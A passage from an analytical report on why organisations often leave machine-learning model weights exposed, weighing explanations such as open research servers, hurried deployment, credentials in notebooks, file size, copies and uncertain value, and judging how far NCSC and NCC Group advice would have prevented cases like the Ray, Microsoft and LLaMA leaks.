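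In several cases, the same fault exposed models and ordinary files together. The open container registries served their owners' other programs as well as their models, and the registries in Trend Micro's first sample contained no models. Microsoft's link also gave access to employees' backups. The NovelAI intruder got source code, and the Fireworks intruder got keys and datasets. A model stored in the same bucket or registry as other files has the same access controls as those files.

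Chris Anley, chief scientist of the British security company NCC Group, writes in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that it is "fairly common" for outsiders to be able to reach model files in storage buckets with lax permissions. He bases this on the company's security tests for customers and gives no count. Taken together, the evidence supports the claim that many organisations guard their models badly, but it is much weaker support for the claim that they guard them worse than their other software and data.

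### Research tools, hurry and divided teams

People who train models spend much of their time on experiments, and their tools make experiments easy. A notebook server, for instance, lets a team run code close to its data through a web page. Anley regularly finds such servers with little or no protection. He also describes training servers for the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and MXNet that "default to open", so anyone who can reach one can run code on it. The makers of these servers assume that a firewall or private network protects each one.

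Anley objects that companies often run training and the live service in the same cloud environment and let the two communicate for convenience. Some also feed data from the live service back into training. A tool that was safe in a closed laboratory, such as Ray, then becomes a way into the company. But MongoDB was never a research tool and had the same weakness for almost nine years, so this cause isn't unique to machine learning.

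The break-in at Hugging Face suggests the same. A loader that runs strangers' programs is convenient for researchers but dangerous on a company's production machines. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that systems for processing datasets get "almost none" of the scrutiny that companies give their applications. But he said this was also true of the systems that build and install ordinary software. If he is right, companies neglect the systems behind their products whether or not those systems handle models.

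The most common explanation is that companies rush to adopt AI and release models. IBM writes of "do-it-now AI adoption", and *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that train and deploy models, blames the pressure to release models before competitors do. Neither source measured this pressure. *Towards Secure MLOps* also claims that the Ray attackers took more than a billion dollars' worth of data, whereas Oligo's estimate of almost a billion dollars was for the value of the hardware at risk.

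IBM's survey data is consistent with organisations hurrying to deploy AI. The share that required approval from the IT department before deployment fell from 45% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. The 2025 figure covered only the 37% of organisations that had an AI policy, so about 17% of all organisations had such a rule. If IBM calculated the 2026 figure in the same way, the share of all organisations fell to about 12%.

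Hurry could not explain why a server stays without a password, though it could explain why someone installs it that way. Microsoft's link was open for almost three years, and someone took the time to extend it by another thirty. Anyscale considered a login for Ray and argued against relying on one. MongoDB's makers were in a kind of hurry too, because they wanted new users to get started within minutes, but that had nothing to do with AI.

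Data scientists often work outside the security department, and only 19% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study coordinated their AI governance and security teams. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that data science courses don't always teach security. Yet data scientists may have more access than other developers, because their experiments need large amounts of data. In The Daily Swig's *Take threats against machine learning systems seriously, security firm warns*, Anley said that developers now often have "extremely powerful credentials".

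Suppose a data scientist at the insurer needs the key to the claims letters today. It should be stored in a credential vault, a separate service for secrets, but another department has to buy and run the vault, and she may have no authority to ask for one. She types the key into her notebook instead, and the model is ready by the evening. Anley puts staff turnover in the technology industry at around 20% a year. At that rate, two people a year would leave a team of ten that shares the notebook, and the key they know would still work unless someone replaced it.

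IBM's test attacks support this explanation, because the intruder found the password for the model registry in a notebook. Microsoft's researchers likewise published their link themselves. But Microsoft's security software had found that link, and someone had dismissed the warning, so closer supervision doesn't always help. Anley also describes passwords in code as extremely common in modern software generally. Machine learning may differ in how much data one such password gives access to.

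### Size, copies and readable files

Another explanation is the size of model files. Programmers keep source code in a version-control system such as Git, which records every change and who made it. A colleague can review a change before it takes effect, and scanning tools can search the files for passwords. NCSC notes that large files may limit the choice of such systems. Many models therefore end up in storage buckets, where nobody reviews changes and a download may leave no record.

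Putting the model into Git would create a different problem, because a copy of a repository normally includes its whole history. If the insurer stored twelve versions of its 140 GB model there, each engineer's copy would contain all twelve complete models, about 1.7 TB. A bucket is more sensible, provided the company adds the logging and permissions that a code repository would have provided.

File size probably contributed to Microsoft's mistake, because the researchers needed somewhere for people to download large models. It can't explain the exposure of small models or the open container registries, which store and track images of many sizes. Large files also take longer to steal, which helps the defender. Film studios and engineering firms have files too big for Git as well, so the difficulty isn't unique to models.

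Copies multiply faster with models than with most other files, largely because of checkpoints. Anley often finds old versions of models on disks and in backups. If each of the insurer's nineteen copies had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one became exposed would be

$$1-0.99^{19}\approx 17\%$$

The unfinished weights at Fireworks may have been copies of this kind. Source code also exists in many copies, but each belongs to one of the developers, while an old checkpoint may belong to someone who has left the company. The LLaMA leak counts against this explanation, because Meta had approved each recipient individually and the model still leaked.

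A system also needs read access to the whole model to answer even one question. A database can restrict each user to certain records, so the insurer could limit each broker to his own clients. Anley points out that a trained model has no such internal permissions, because training combines all the data in one file. Anyone who can load the model has access to everything it learned from the claims letters.

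This is the best explanation for the models on phones and in antivirus products, because anyone who owned the phone or the product could always get at the decrypted weights. Ordinary programs must also be readable to run, but their makers seldom depend on keeping the installed program secret. The explanation doesn't work for registries and buckets, where only the company's own machines needed to read the files but the company had given everyone access.

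### What a model is worth

Companies decide how much to spend on protection partly by estimating what a loss would cost. For customer data, they can use published figures such as those in IBM's 2025 study, which put the average cost of a breach at $160 per customer record and found that 32% of the breaches led to fines. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for stolen models.

The answer depends on what the company counts. Suppose the insurer spent 20,000 dollars on computing time to fine-tune the claims model. Judged by that bill, the model is worth less than a company car. But if a thief could extract details about 3,000 claimants from the weights, IBM's average would put the damage at

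$$3{,}000\times \$160=\$480{,}000$$

or 24 times as much. A rival who used the model to undercut the insurer might do more harm still, though no accountant could say how much in advance.

Uncertainty about what a model is worth could explain why ordinary companies protect their models less well than the leading developers do. As far as outsiders can tell, models that cost many millions of dollars to train have the strongest protection. BlackBerry also knew what its Cylance model was worth, because the model was central to a product it sold, and it encrypted the file. Source code and other trade secrets have no agreed price either, so uncertainty about value can explain why a company protects customer data better than models, but not why it would protect its code better.

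### Whether the standard advice would have helped

NCSC advises any organisation that uses machine learning to treat models as crucial assets, limit and log access to them, make named people accountable for them and dispose of old ones properly. NCC Group's advice is more technical. Anley tells companies to secure the storage behind their models, separate training machines from other networks and handle models with the same care as code.

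| Case | Most relevant advice | Given by | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | separate training machines from other networks | NCC Group | would have kept out strangers on the internet |
| Ollama, registries, DeepSeek | let in only people who need access | both | would have stopped anonymous visitors |
| Vertex AI | give each account only the access it needs | both | would have worked if customers had replaced the default accounts |
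| Microsoft's link | limit access, and know who has it | NCSC | would have helped if someone had known what the link opened |
| Fireworks | require a second proof of identity; keep keys in a vault | NCSC; NCC Group | uncertain, because Fireworks hasn't explained how the intruder got the credentials |
| NovelAI | the same | NCSC; NCC Group | uncertain, because the way in is unknown |
| Hugging Face | accept data only from trusted sources | both | impractical for a company that hosts strangers' files |
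| LLaMA and Mistral | let in only people who need access | both | little, because the leak came from people with permission |
| Cylance and NeuralHash | none that prevents copying | neither | none |

The advice works best for the open servers, and a security consultant would give the same advice about a customer database. NCSC acknowledges that the ways to protect such data are "not unique to AI or ML". NCC Group lists three measures specifically against model stealing, but only secure storage is aimed at someone who copies the file, as in these cases. The other two, limits on how often users can query the model and alerts about heavy use, are mainly for someone who imitates the model from its answers.

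Encryption is first on NCSC's list of good practice, but it would have stopped few of these thefts by itself. Microsoft and BlackBerry were already using it. NCSC also suggests having two people approve sensitive operations where necessary. That could stop an employee from downloading a model alone, but Meta had approved the people who received LLaMA and could hardly have supervised each of them afterwards.

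Hugging Face's business is to accept datasets, so it could not refuse unfamiliar ones. It could have followed Anley's advice about notebooks, which is to confine users' code so that it can't reach the rest of the machine. But the intruders escaped the worker's restricted environment, so each internal cluster would also have needed its own credential.

The NCSC published its principles in August 2022, two months before the NovelAI theft. Nearly four years later, 60% of the organisations in IBM's study didn't report using access controls on their models and data.
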